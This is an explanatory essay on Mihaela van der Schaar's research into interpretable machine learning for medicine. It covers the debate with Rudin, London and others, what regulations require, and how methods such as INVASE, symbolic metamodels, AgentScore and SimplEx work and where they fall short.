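# Mihaela van der Schaar on interpretable machine learning in medicine

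## Why van der Schaar says clinical models must be explainable, and who disagrees

Hospitals and researchers use machine learning models, computer programs that learn patterns from past patient records, to estimate, for example, a person's risk of a heart attack or chance of surviving a transplant. Mihaela van der Schaar is professor of machine learning, artificial intelligence and medicine at the University of Cambridge, where her lab builds such models. She argues that clinicians, patients, researchers and regulators need to know why a model predicts what it does, so accuracy alone does not make it usable.

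Her concern is the black-box model, which turns inputs into predictions in a way that a person cannot readily follow. A large neural network is the standard example. Its developers can write out every step of its arithmetic, but this does not help a doctor understand its predictions. Van der Schaar and her co-authors use "interpretability" to mean the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a prediction. To achieve it, developers can build an inherently interpretable model, such as a short equation or a decision tree, that is simple enough for a person to read directly. Or they can keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for the trained model without changing it. Much of van der Schaar's work takes the second approach.

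Van der Schaar set out her reasons in *Interpretability*, a 2020 post on her lab's website. Her team had built AutoPrognosis, a decision-support system, first for cardiovascular disease and later for cystic fibrosis and breast cancer. It significantly outperformed the best existing methods. The team then had to ask why it was better and what medicine could learn from it, and the accuracy figures did not help answer either question. She wrote that clinicians will lack confidence in a recommendation given without reasons, and that patients will find it hard to use one when giving informed consent.

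One clinician told van der Schaar that he would rather use an older, less accurate model that he trusted than a newer, more accurate one that he could not understand. She sympathised. If a model gave patient A a high risk of dying after a heart transplant, so that patient B should go first, she too would want to know why before deciding. The transplant example is the better argument, because the clinician only stated a preference, which might be mistaken, while knowing the reason for a prediction can change the transplant decision. If the surgeon learns that the prediction depends on a blood result they know was mistyped, they can disregard the prediction.

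Van der Schaar summed up her demands in four points. Users should understand how the model makes predictions (transparency); be able to understand, quantify and manage risk; be confident that the model will not learn biases; and be able to draw new knowledge from it. Explanations help most directly with the first and last. Quantifying risk also requires error rates and measures of uncertainty, and explaining a single prediction cannot show that a model is fair across groups of patients.

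### Five audiences and five kinds of explanation

Van der Schaar was already stressing in 2020 that different users want different things from the same model. In an interview that year, Omaar's *5 Q's for Mihaela van der Schaar*, she reserved the word "explainability" for interpretability tailored to a particular user. She also asked clinicians what they wanted. Over 40 healthcare professionals attended a session on the subject, the van der Schaar Lab's *Revolutionizing Healthcare* (2021), and about 500 clinicians had joined her engagement sessions by the time of a conference talk summarised in AIhub's *#IJCAI2022 invited talk* (2022). Clinicians wanted to see the features (inputs such as age or tumour size) and the past patients behind a prediction. They also wanted explanations in terms of patients they had picked themselves, and equations describing how disease works.

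In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* (2023), Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar identified five groups of stakeholders (model developers, medical researchers, regulators, clinicians and patients). They listed questions each group might ask and matched them to five kinds of post hoc explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What the user gets | Groups whose questions it answers | Main weakness |
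|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | The importance of each feature to the prediction | All five | Takes features one at a time, though they often act together |
| Example-based | Other patients whom the model treats as similar | Regulators, clinicians, patients | The user may not see why the model treats them as similar |
| Concept-based | Whether the model uses a medical concept that the user defines through examples | Developers, regulators, clinicians | The user has to supply the concept |
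| Model-based | A metamodel: a second, more readable model fitted to reproduce the first one's predictions | Researchers, regulators | Only a proxy, and less exact the simpler it is |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the input that would alter the prediction | Researchers, regulators, clinicians, patients | Several different answers can be right for one patient |

Suppose a black-box model puts a 61-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure at high risk of a heart attack. Her doctor asks what drove the estimate. A feature-based explanation that is instance-wise, meaning it explains her prediction rather than the model in general, might rank smoking as the most important factor and blood pressure second. The doctor then asks which earlier patients she resembles. If most of them had kidney disease and she does not, the doctor has reason to doubt the estimate, and more reason if the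 model got those patients wrong. A regulator might ask whether the model has picked up an established concept such as poor kidney function, which no single input records. A researcher might want to know whether smoking does more harm when blood pressure is high, and would look for that in the equation of a metamodel.

The woman herself asks what she can change. A counterfactual explanation might show that the model would have put her at moderate risk if she had been a non-smoker, but it cannot establish whether her actual risk would fall that far if she quit. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals are causal for the model but not necessarily for the world that the data describe. Yet they also recommend counterfactuals to clinicians as a guide to what would improve a patient's condition, which goes further than the method allows.

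The three authors used their own judgement to match groups to explanations. They call their questions representative, and they did not test whether the recommended kind of explanation helps a regulator or a patient understand the model better.

### Rudin: replace the black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that where lives or liberty are at stake, developers should build inherently interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes.

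Rudin's central argument is that no explanation of a true black box can be completely faithful to what the model does. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model in readable form, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no good reason to trust it for any case.

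Even a model that closely imitates another's outputs can misrepresent how the other produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of one that doesn't.

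Rudin's second claim, which makes this proposal practical, is that developers usually give up little by avoiding black boxes. With structured data and meaningful features, Rudin writes, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, it was able to find and correct errors in the data, which improved performance significantly. Rudin also reports that three rules using age, sex and past offences predict reoffending in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box where an interpretable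 model performs equally well.

Imrie and colleagues reply that black boxes have become standard for images, text and mixed data, and have outperformed simpler models in some other settings. They add that some users may be unable to follow even a simple model's rationale.

The first reply is strong for images but weaker elsewhere. AutoPrognosis worked mostly on structured patient data, where Rudin expects little difference between complex and interpretable models. Imrie and colleagues cite a cardiovascular study by van der Schaar's group, on 423,604 participants in the UK Biobank research database, in which a complex model outperformed simpler ones, but they concede that this is "far from always the case". Whether a complex model is more accurate therefore has to be tested for each task, and Rudin's milder proposal, that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how well interpretable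 methods do, would help. Imrie and colleagues' second reply is true but does little to support their position, because a user who cannot follow a decision tree can also be given examples and counterfactuals for it, and can check them against the tree itself.

They could have made a better reply to the faithfulness argument, which is strongest against explanations that claim to stand in for the whole model. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The model ignored this patient's age" may be exactly right even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, makes the related argument that even approximations can improve users' working understanding of a black box and help clinicians justify decisions. Rudin also makes a concession when discussing a neural network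 that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on chest X-rays, which described the equipment and not the patient's anatomy. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the fault. A rough explanation may therefore be enough to catch gross errors of that kind.

### London: proven accuracy can be enough

The philosopher Alex John London objects that doctors do not need to know how a model works if there is good evidence that it does. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) present his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before disagreeing with it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still do not know how it works. In both cases, good evidence that the treatment worked was enough. London argues that choosing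 a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk, and he calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that risk.

A reason that people can understand may still be a bad one. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue made recurrence less likely. The theory was plausible and easy to follow, but it harmed patients for years before clinical trials proved it false. Patients may side with London. Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

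Imrie and colleagues see "merit in this argument" and answer it in two sentences. They say that researchers should strive for a deeper understanding of their models, and that clinicians will not widely adopt models without thorough auditing and comprehension. The answer is thin because the first claim is an aspiration and the second is a prediction for which they offer no evidence at that point.

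Hatherley and colleagues make a better argument. If enough clinicians refuse to use a black box, its accuracy benefits nobody, so designers have a reason to respect clinicians' preference for explainable models even if it is a prejudice. This gives more weight to van der Schaar's anecdote about the sceptical clinician. They add that a more accurate diagnosis does not necessarily make a patient healthier, since much depends on how doctors and patients act on it.

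Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the comparison with drugs also has a weak point, because findings about a model's accuracy do not carry over to new settings the way findings about a drug's effects do. Another hospital may label its data differently, treat different patients or use different cameras. Grote cites research showing that many models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. London's natural answer is to test models at more hospitals and keep testing them after deployment. Grote doubts that more and better data alone will be enough, because medical datasets are small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and there are too many such false clues to remove.

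Both sides want testing, but they disagree about whether looking inside a model finds faults that testing would miss. The Covid models suggest that it can. This only partly supports van der Schaar, because Hatherley and colleagues think post hoc methods cannot currently find such faults, and Grote prefers interpretability by design, including neural networks built with readable parts.

### What the law requires

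Imrie and colleagues also argue that regulations in many healthcare systems now require a clear understanding of models before deployment. Their evidence does not establish this. For the United States, they quote the Food and Drug Administration as demanding "transparency about the function and modifications of medical devices", but the document they cite is a nonbinding framework proposed in 2019. A manufacturer could also meet that demand by describing what a device does and how it has changed, without explaining any individual prediction.

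On European law, they quote the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but wrongly place it in Article 22. It appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15, which list what organisations must tell people about the use of their data. Article 22, whose opening Rudin quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The duty to describe the logic applies at least to the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, but a doctor who weighs a model's estimate and then decides has arguably not made a solely automated decision. Rudin adds that the law doesn't make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful.

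The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to what Imrie and colleagues had in mind. Its Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not ban black boxes or prescribe any kind of post hoc explanation. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical systems that lack explanations.

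### How her position has moved

In her lab's 2020 post, van der Schaar wrote that her team was "very close to solving the problem of interpretability". She based this on two of the lab's methods and wrote that with them "we can now have our cake and eat it". INVASE picks out the features that matter for each patient, and symbolic metamodels turn a black-box model into an equation.

Her later statements are more guarded. AIhub reported that in the 2022 talk she said concise, transparent and generalisable methods would come only once researchers had distilled the laws of medicine into governing equations, a far more distant goal. A year later, Imrie and colleagues called interpretability methods imperfect. They wrote that the methods do not capture exactly how a model works, and that different methods have led to different conclusions about the same model. For the woman of 61, one method could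 attribute the model's prediction to her smoking and another to her blood pressure, and her doctor would have no way to know which was right.

Since then the lab has given much of its attention to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and to agents, systems that reason and take actions towards a goal. *AI Agents*, a post on the lab's site from about 2025, describes "copilots" such as CliMB, which guides clinicians through building and interpreting a predictive model in conversation, without programming. The stated aim is to extend human capability "without replacing human judgment". In *Clinical Trials as Continuously Learning Systems*, a white paper from about the start of 2026, van der Schaar proposed teams of agents that would look for weaknesses in a planned drug trial. She specified that both the agents and the simulated patients they reason about should use interpretable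 models that make "assumptions, uncertainties, and decision logic explicit".

In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) argue that interpretability "does not guarantee deployability". A doctor may understand a regression formula but be unable to calculate it at the bedside. The paper's system, AgentScore, therefore produces checklists. A language model proposes yes-or-no rules in a restricted format but never scores patients. Ordinary statistical software tests the rules on patient data, discards the weak and redundant ones and selects a handful. Each rule a patient meets adds one point, and a total at or above a threshold means high risk.

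One checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis has four rules, and a patient who scores at least two points counts as high risk. Three of the rules concern FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for someone like them. A patient gets one point for a fall of at least 15% from the best reading in five years, one for a current value of 50% or less, and another for 30% or less. The fourth rule covers long courses of intravenous antibiotics. A patient at 28% meets both rules on current value, so that reading alone makes them high risk. Any doctor can see this and dispute it, and because the checklist is itself the model, there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

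Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists beat earlier methods for generating scores. They also came close to more flexible interpretable models on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. That comparison does not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a checklist over the best black box. Still, the approach is close to what Rudin recommended in 2018, while accepting that black boxes could help discover knowledge as long as they were not the final product.

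Agents that run a whole diagnostic work-up are harder to reduce to a checklist, because they choose which tests to order as well as what to conclude. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (November 2026) notes that a language model has outperformed physicians on 76 emergency-room cases, and that current agents leave only text as a record of their reasoning. Doctors reviewing a missed diagnosis ask what the team knew at each step and why it did or did not order a test. To answer those questions about an agent, they would need a record of the options it weighed, in a form they could measure and run again.

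## Explaining a model by its key features or by an equation

In 2020, van der Schaar claimed to be very close to solving interpretability, based on INVASE's lists of features and the equations of symbolic metamodels. Either kind of explanation helps a doctor only if it is faithful to the model. Otherwise, the doctor could trust a prediction for a reason that played no part in it.

### INVASE: a different list for each patient

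In *INVASE*, Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) tried to find, for each patient, the smallest set of features that predicts the outcome as well as the full record does. Trying every combination is impractical because 31 features already allow more than two billion, so they trained three neural networks together instead.

The selector network receives the patient's whole record and gives each feature a probability of selection, say 0.9 for smoking and 0.2 for height. The program then randomly selects or excludes each feature according to its probability and records the result in a mask, a row of ones and zeros. The predictor network receives the mask and the values of the selected features, and estimates the probability of each outcome. The baseline network also estimates these probabilities, but from the full record.

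The program compares both estimates with the true outcome. The predictor's error minus the baseline's error measures how much hiding the other features worsened the estimate, and the program adds a fixed penalty for every feature selected. Training makes the selector more likely to produce that mask for similar patients when this total is low, and less likely when it is high. The selector learns by trial and error because the usual method of training a network, following the slope of the error, does not work through a random draw. Subtracting the baseline's error makes the total steadier, since otherwise any mask would look bad for a patient whose outcome is hard to predict.

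The penalty also allows the number of features to differ by patient. INVASE measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per feature. If adding blood pressure raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.8, the error falls by 0.29, which is more than the penalty, so training favours including it. If adding height raises the probability from 0.78 to 0.80, the error falls by only 0.03, so training favours leaving it out. One patient may need two features and another ten. L2X, the earlier method introduced in *Learning to Explain*, requires the user to fix the same number of features for all patients in advance.

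Yoon's doctoral thesis, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine* (2020), reports tests of INVASE and L2X on simulated records. The team wrote the rules that generated the outcomes, so it knew which of the 11 features mattered. In three of the six datasets, the value of the eleventh feature determined which of two rules applied. On those three, INVASE found between 85% and almost 100% of the relevant features, and at most about 10% of its selections were irrelevant. L2X found 75% to 83%, and 17% to 26% of its selections were irrelevant. When the team added 89 features that had no effect, INVASE still did better than L2X but became much less reliable. On one dataset, it found only 66% of the relevant features, and about 40% of its selections were irrelevant.

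The clinical tests covered 40,409 patients with chronic heart failure, each described by 31 features, and 38,001 people from cancer screening trials, each described by 106. For heart failure patients, INVASE selected 42.5% of the features on average, or about 13, which is a lot for a doctor to weigh during an appointment. It selected more for patients with diabetes (53%) than for those without (39%).

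Nobody knows which features matter for each real patient, so Yoon measured how well the selected features predicted outcomes. For death within three years among the heart failure patients, the AUC was 0.722 with INVASE's selections and 0.720 without INVASE. For death from prostate cancer within ten years, it was 0.673 with INVASE's selections and 0.657 without. INVASE also beat seven other ways of selecting features on both datasets. The selections therefore kept the information needed for prediction, but these tests cannot show that a doctor would learn the right reasons from them.

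The clinical tests also did not explain an existing clinical model. Yoon notes that INVASE can be trained either on outcomes from patient records or on another model's predictions. It explains the other model only in the second case, and the clinical tests used real deaths. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many explanation methods, therefore treats INVASE's own predictor as the model that it explains. This matters to a hospital that wants to audit a model it has bought. If that model relies on a clerical code unrelated to the disease, INVASE trained on patient outcomes could list sensible symptoms and miss the fault.

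### How a selection can encode the answer

INVASE's list of features can mislead even as an explanation of its own predictor. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that methods such as INVASE and L2X can score well with selections that explain nothing.

The problem comes from training the selector and predictor together. The selector receives the whole record, so it can work out the likely outcome and pass it on through the mask. Suppose it selects only age for patients who will probably die and only height for patients who will probably survive. The predictor can then learn to predict death whenever the mask includes age, without using anyone's actual age. Accuracy would be high and the penalty low, but the doctor would wrongly conclude that the patient's age had raised the risk.

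Jethani and colleagues proved that training can favor this. If the features fully determine the outcome, and there are at least as many features as possible outcomes, selecting at most one feature per patient best meets the training goal. When the outcome is uncertain, the mask can encode a probability instead, and 31 features allow about two billion masks, which is more than enough. In one demonstration, L2X identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel of each image.

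They also showed that these methods tend to leave out features that determine which other features matter. One example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin result, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if the result is normal, a chest X-ray might be more useful. The selector can use troponin to choose between the two and then pass on only the chosen scan, so the doctor would never learn that troponin had mattered.

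Yoon had already noticed something similar. In one simulated dataset, INVASE almost never selected the eleventh feature for one group of records, although that feature determined which rule applied to them. Yoon attributed this to the fact that the selector needed the feature but the predictor did not. This explains the omission, but it is still a problem because a doctor wants to know about troponin whichever network uses it.

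As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. These masks carry no information about the patient, so the predictor cannot learn a code from them. The selector then has to find features whose values help this independently trained predictor. Their test for other methods, EVAL-X, applies the same idea by passing each method's selections to a separate evaluator trained on random masks. The results on the handwritten digits and two radiologists' average rankings of the methods on 50 chest X-rays (1 is best) were as follows.

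| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator | Radiologists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |

L2X's score with the separate evaluator is close to guessing among ten digits, which strongly suggests that its selections encoded the answer. INVASE's result is harder to interpret, because Jethani and colleagues say that it seemed to train poorly with so many pixels and selected much the same pixels whatever the digit. Its selections were clearly bad, but the drop to 50.3% does not establish that they encoded the answer. The radiologists' rankings are weaker evidence about faithfulness. The radiologists judged whether the selected regions contained enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, but a model may reach its answer from something that no radiologist would look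 at.

On simulated records with 11 features, which are closer to ordinary patient data, INVASE's accuracy fell by only about 2 to 5 percentage points under the separate evaluator. But it selected the feature that determined which rule applied in only 38% to 47% of cases, while REAL-X selected it every time. For patient records, the better-supported concern is therefore that INVASE will omit a feature like troponin. However, up to 11% of REAL-X's selections on these records were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% of INVASE's. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2024, when *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* included INVASE in its comparisons.

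### Symbolic metamodels: turning a model into an equation

In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) try to find an equation for how a model combines features, which even a faithful list of the features does not show. Unlike INVASE in its clinical tests, their method starts from an already trained model. It requires only the ability to enter a patient's features and read the model's prediction.

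They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so all possible patients lie in a square if there are two features, a cube if there are three, and so on. They then look for the equation g that minimizes the squared difference from the black box f, (g(x) − f(x))², averaged over that whole space.

To make the search manageable, Alaa and van der Schaar break g into functions of one variable. A theorem by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov shows that any continuous function can be built this way, by putting each feature through its own curve, adding the results, putting the total through another curve, and adding up several terms made this way. In practice they use a simpler form, a sum with one curve for each feature and one for each product of two features.

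Each curve is a Meijer G-function, one of a very broad family of functions that are defined by an integral and whose shapes depend on a handful of adjustable numbers. One setting of these numbers gives e^(−x), another gives log(1 + x), and others give a straight line or a cosine. Settings in between give variants and mixtures. The program can therefore move from one type of formula to another by changing the numbers gradually, without choosing among formulas in advance.

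That makes gradient descent possible. The program draws random points from the space of possible patients, compares f and g there, works out which small change to each number would reduce the squared difference, makes the changes and repeats. If the result is not an acceptable kind of expression, the program looks for a nearby one that is, and uses a polynomial if it finds none. In one test the true function was e^(−3x), and the method recovered e^(−2.99x) multiplied by a factor very close to 1. Symbolic regression, an older technique that builds formulas from a fixed list of parts, returned x² − 1.9x + 0.9, which fits fairly well but has the wrong form.

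The paper illustrates what a doctor could do with such an equation using an invented model of cardiovascular risk, where x1 is age and x2 is blood pressure, both scaled:

g = x1·x2·(1 − x2·e^(−x1))

For a patient in the middle of both ranges, x1 = x2 = 0.5. Since e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, the bracket comes to 0.697 and g to about 0.174. To find out which feature matters more for this patient, take the slope of g in each direction:

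- For age, the slope is x2·(1 − x2·e^(−x1)) + x1·x2²·e^(−x1), or about 0.424.
- For blood pressure, it is x1·(1 − 2·x2·e^(−x1)), or about 0.197.

A small increase in scaled age therefore raises this patient's predicted risk about twice as much as an equal increase in scaled blood pressure. For an older patient with low blood pressure, at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.2, blood pressure has the larger effect, with slopes of about 0.20 for age and 0.75 for blood pressure. The same equation gives an instance-wise explanation for every patient and shows how the two features interact.

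The equation can also reveal a strange prediction. At x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.9, the slope for blood pressure is negative, so for a young patient with very high blood pressure, a further rise would lower the predicted risk. A doctor would rightly object, but the equation alone doesn't show whether the black box makes this mistake or the equation fits it badly there. Someone would have to enter those values into the black box to find out.

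The fit can be poor. The simplified form that Alaa and van der Schaar use in practice cannot reproduce even this illustrative equation exactly, because the term x1·x2²·e^(−x1) is not a sum of separate functions of x1, x2 and x1·x2. Kolmogorov's guarantee applies only to the fuller form.

Others have also questioned whether the equations are readable. NeurIPS, which published the paper, recorded that its reviewers valued the work but questioned the limited evaluation and the case for calling the equations "interpretable", and that the reply from Alaa and van der Schaar settled some of these concerns. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) objects that training is very unlikely to produce a G-function that people can interpret. Clinicians could not use an equation full of unfamiliar special functions, even if a mathematician would find it exact.

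### The breast cancer test

Alaa and van der Schaar applied the method to 2,000 breast cancer patients from a UK registry. They trained XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, to predict death within five years from age, tumour size, tumour grade, the number of lymph nodes involved and oestrogen-receptor status. In five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four fifths of the patients and tests it on the rest, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, the risk equation doctors most commonly used.

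Alaa and van der Schaar then converted XGBoost into an equation. They write that clinicians can use it to apply the accurate model "without worrying about its original black-box nature". However, the 0.833 is XGBoost's AUC, and the main text gives none for the equation. An AUC of 0.82 for the equation would have made their case strong, but at 0.77 the conversion would have lost most of XGBoost's advantage over PREDICT.

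The missing figure matters more because of the use they propose. They say that criteria from the American Joint Committee on Cancer, which sets standards for classifying cancers, require prognostic models to be transparent equations. Publishing an approximate equation while XGBoost still makes the predictions would hardly meet that requirement. Doctors would have to predict with the equation itself, so they would need to know how accurate it is.

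The method measures how well the equation fits the black box at points drawn uniformly from the space of possible patients, but real patients cluster in parts of that space. Large tumours tend to go with more affected lymph nodes, for example, while uniform draws pair the two at random. Oestrogen-receptor status is either positive or negative, but a uniform draw can give it a value such as 0.4, which no patient has. An equation could therefore fit well across the whole space but poorly for the women a clinic treats. Comparing the equation with the black box on real patients' records would be an easy check.

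The method also suits only models with few features, as Alaa and van der Schaar acknowledge. The equation needs a curve for each feature and each pair of features, which means 15 curves for five features. The 31 features in the heart failure data would need 496, too many for a reader to follow.

### From explaining black boxes to replacing them

*Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which van der Schaar co-wrote, offered a way to avoid the growing number of terms. Its algorithm, Symbolic Pursuit, builds each term by taking a weighted sum of the features and putting it through a single curve, and adds terms as needed. The resulting equation can be much shorter, but each term mixes several features, so a doctor who wants to know the effect of tumour size may have to trace it through every term.

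The lab's most ambitious use of metamodels was Adjutorium, a breast cancer model published in 2021. Ahmed Alaa had described it earlier in a doctoral thesis, *Discovering Data-Driven Actionable Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support*, under the surname Ibrahim. Adjutorium combines four kinds of machine learning model and predicts survival for each of the ten years after surgery, with and without additional treatment (Ibrahim, 2019). The team trained it on 316,690 patients in England and tested it on another 79,172 there and 571,635 in the United States.

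For death from breast cancer within ten years, Adjutorium's AUC among the English test patients was 0.824, against 0.729 for PREDICT. The thesis also includes a fairer comparison, with a Cox model that the team trained on the same English data. This standard survival equation, which adds up weighted features, reached 0.784. It therefore achieved more than half of Adjutorium's gain over PREDICT, and machine learning added the rest. For death from any cause, the Cox model scored 0.773, barely above PREDICT's 0.771, while Adjutorium reached 0.813. These results are better evidence than the 2,000-patient test that a black box can improve on a readable model even with a few well-chosen clinical features.

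The team then used symbolic metamodelling to write Adjutorium as a risk equation. The equation has one part that applies to all patients and another whose weights depend on tumour grade and oestrogen-receptor status. Ibrahim reports that the equation revealed interactions, left out of earlier models, between tumour grade and the other features. Even an approximate metamodel is useful here, because researchers can test each interaction directly on patient data.

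For a doctor advising one woman about chemotherapy, approximation is a bigger problem. The thesis calls the equation "an abstraction" of the four combined models' predictions, so Rudin's objection applies. The doctor cannot tell from the equation alone when it departs from the combined models. Software could reduce this risk by displaying both predictions. If the combined models gave her a 70% chance of surviving ten years and the equation gave 85%, the doctor would know not to rely on the equation in her case. Close agreement would support the number but would not prove that both had reached it for the same reasons.

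AgentScore's checklists avoid this problem because they make the predictions themselves. Adjutorium's results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a hospital might lose by using a readable model this way. On the English patients, the readable Cox model's AUC was 0.04 lower than the black box's, both for breast cancer deaths and for deaths from any cause.

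## Explaining a prediction by similar patients or medical concepts

A readable equation can be nearly as accurate as the black-box model it approximates. In the lecture slides *New frontiers in machine learning interpretability*, van der Schaar reports an AUC of 0.83 for the lab's equation and 0.84 for the black box in predicting five-year breast cancer survival. But rather than think in equations, doctors usually compare a patient with others they have treated and use categories such as tumour grade. The lab has therefore also tried to explain models in those terms.

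Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* that feature importance scores also don't tell the user why the model relies on a feature. If age has the highest score for a man with prostate cancer, his doctor still doesn't know which other patients the model treats as similar to him. Scores are even less informative for images and heart recordings, because a single pixel or instant has no medical meaning on its own.

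### SimplEx: a patient as a mixture of other patients

SimplEx, the method that Crabbé and colleagues propose, uses the latent representations inside a neural network. The network turns a patient's features into a latent representation, which is a list of numbers, and computes its prediction from that list. Two patients with nearly the same latent representation therefore get nearly the same prediction, even if their records look very different.

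The user chooses a set of known patients, called the corpus, who need not come from the model's training data. SimplEx then looks for the weighted mixture of the corpus patients' latent representations that comes closest to the new patient's, using non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the latent representation has only two numbers and the corpus has three patients: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). The network gives them risk scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. A new patient at (0.3, 0.2) is a mixture of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C:

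0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.2)

The same weights reproduce the patient's score:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.31

This works because SimplEx requires the network's last step to be linear, meaning that the step multiplies each latent number by a fixed amount and adds up the results. If the network then converts its scores into probabilities, SimplEx explains the scores.

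A patient at (0.8, 0.8) lies outside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so no mixture of them matches. The closest mixture is half B and half C, at (0.5, 0.5). Its distance from the patient, about 0.42, is the residual. The mixture's score is 0.5, but the network's score for this patient is 0.74, so the explanation is poor. The doctor can tell from the residual not to rely on it.

SimplEx also shows which features link a corpus patient to the new one. It starts from a baseline, which in the prostate cancer tests was an imaginary patient with average features, and gradually changes the baseline's features into the corpus patient's. At each small step it measures how far each feature moves the latent representation. The total for a feature is its integrated Jacobian:

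j = (x − x⁰) × (average of ∂g/∂x along the way)

Here x is the corpus patient's value for the feature, x⁰ is the baseline's value, and ∂g/∂x is the rate at which the latent representation g changes with the feature. SimplEx then counts only the movement in the direction of the new patient. Suppose the baseline is at (0, 0), and B's age accounts for 80% of B's distance from the baseline and a blood test for 20%. For the patient at (0.3, 0.2), B's age explains 55% of the difference from the baseline, B's blood test 14%, and C's features the other 31%.

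Van der Schaar's slides describe SimplEx as suitable for "any ML methods", which is too broad. SimplEx needs a model whose last step is linear and whose output changes smoothly with small changes in a feature, which rules out decision trees.

The weights can also be arbitrary. If the corpus included a patient D at (0.5, 0.5), a mixture of 50% A, 10% B and 40% D would match the patient at (0.3, 0.2) as well as the original mixture. Crabbé and colleagues can guarantee a unique set of weights only if no corpus patient is redundant in this way, which limits the corpus to one more patient than there are latent numbers. Their prostate cancer network had 50 latent numbers, so the limit was 51, but they used corpora of 100 and 1,000 patients. A doctor could therefore see one set of similar patients when a different set would fit equally well.

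### The prostate cancer tests

Crabbé and colleagues trained this network to predict death from prostate cancer, using a US registry of 240,486 patients. It was right for about 85% of test patients. With a corpus of 100 randomly chosen patients, SimplEx reproduced the network's latent representations and scores almost perfectly, using only about five corpus patients each time. Averaging the most similar corpus patients reproduced them less accurately.

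They then tested whether the residual can reveal patients unlike those the model learned from. They mixed 100 American patients with 100 from a British programme, whose patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, and ranked all 200 by their residual from an American corpus. The ranking picked out the British patients more reliably than the averaging methods did, though not perfectly, because some Americans resembled them. A hospital could use the residual to flag patients for whom a model developed elsewhere may be unreliable, which addresses part of Grote's worry about models that move between hospitals.

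Doctors cannot use the residual to detect patients who look familiar but have different outcomes. Crabbé and colleagues illustrate this with two British patients whom the model misclassified. They imagine an American and a British doctor, each with a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country whose outcomes they know. For one patient, both doctors see that the model relates him mostly to people it also misclassified, which gives them reason to doubt the prediction. For the other, the American doctor sees very similar patients, all correctly classified, and has no reason for doubt, but the British doctor sees that the model misclassified the most relevant corpus patient. A small residual would have falsely reassured the American doctor, because it shows only that the network represents the patient much like people in the corpus, not that he will share their outcomes.

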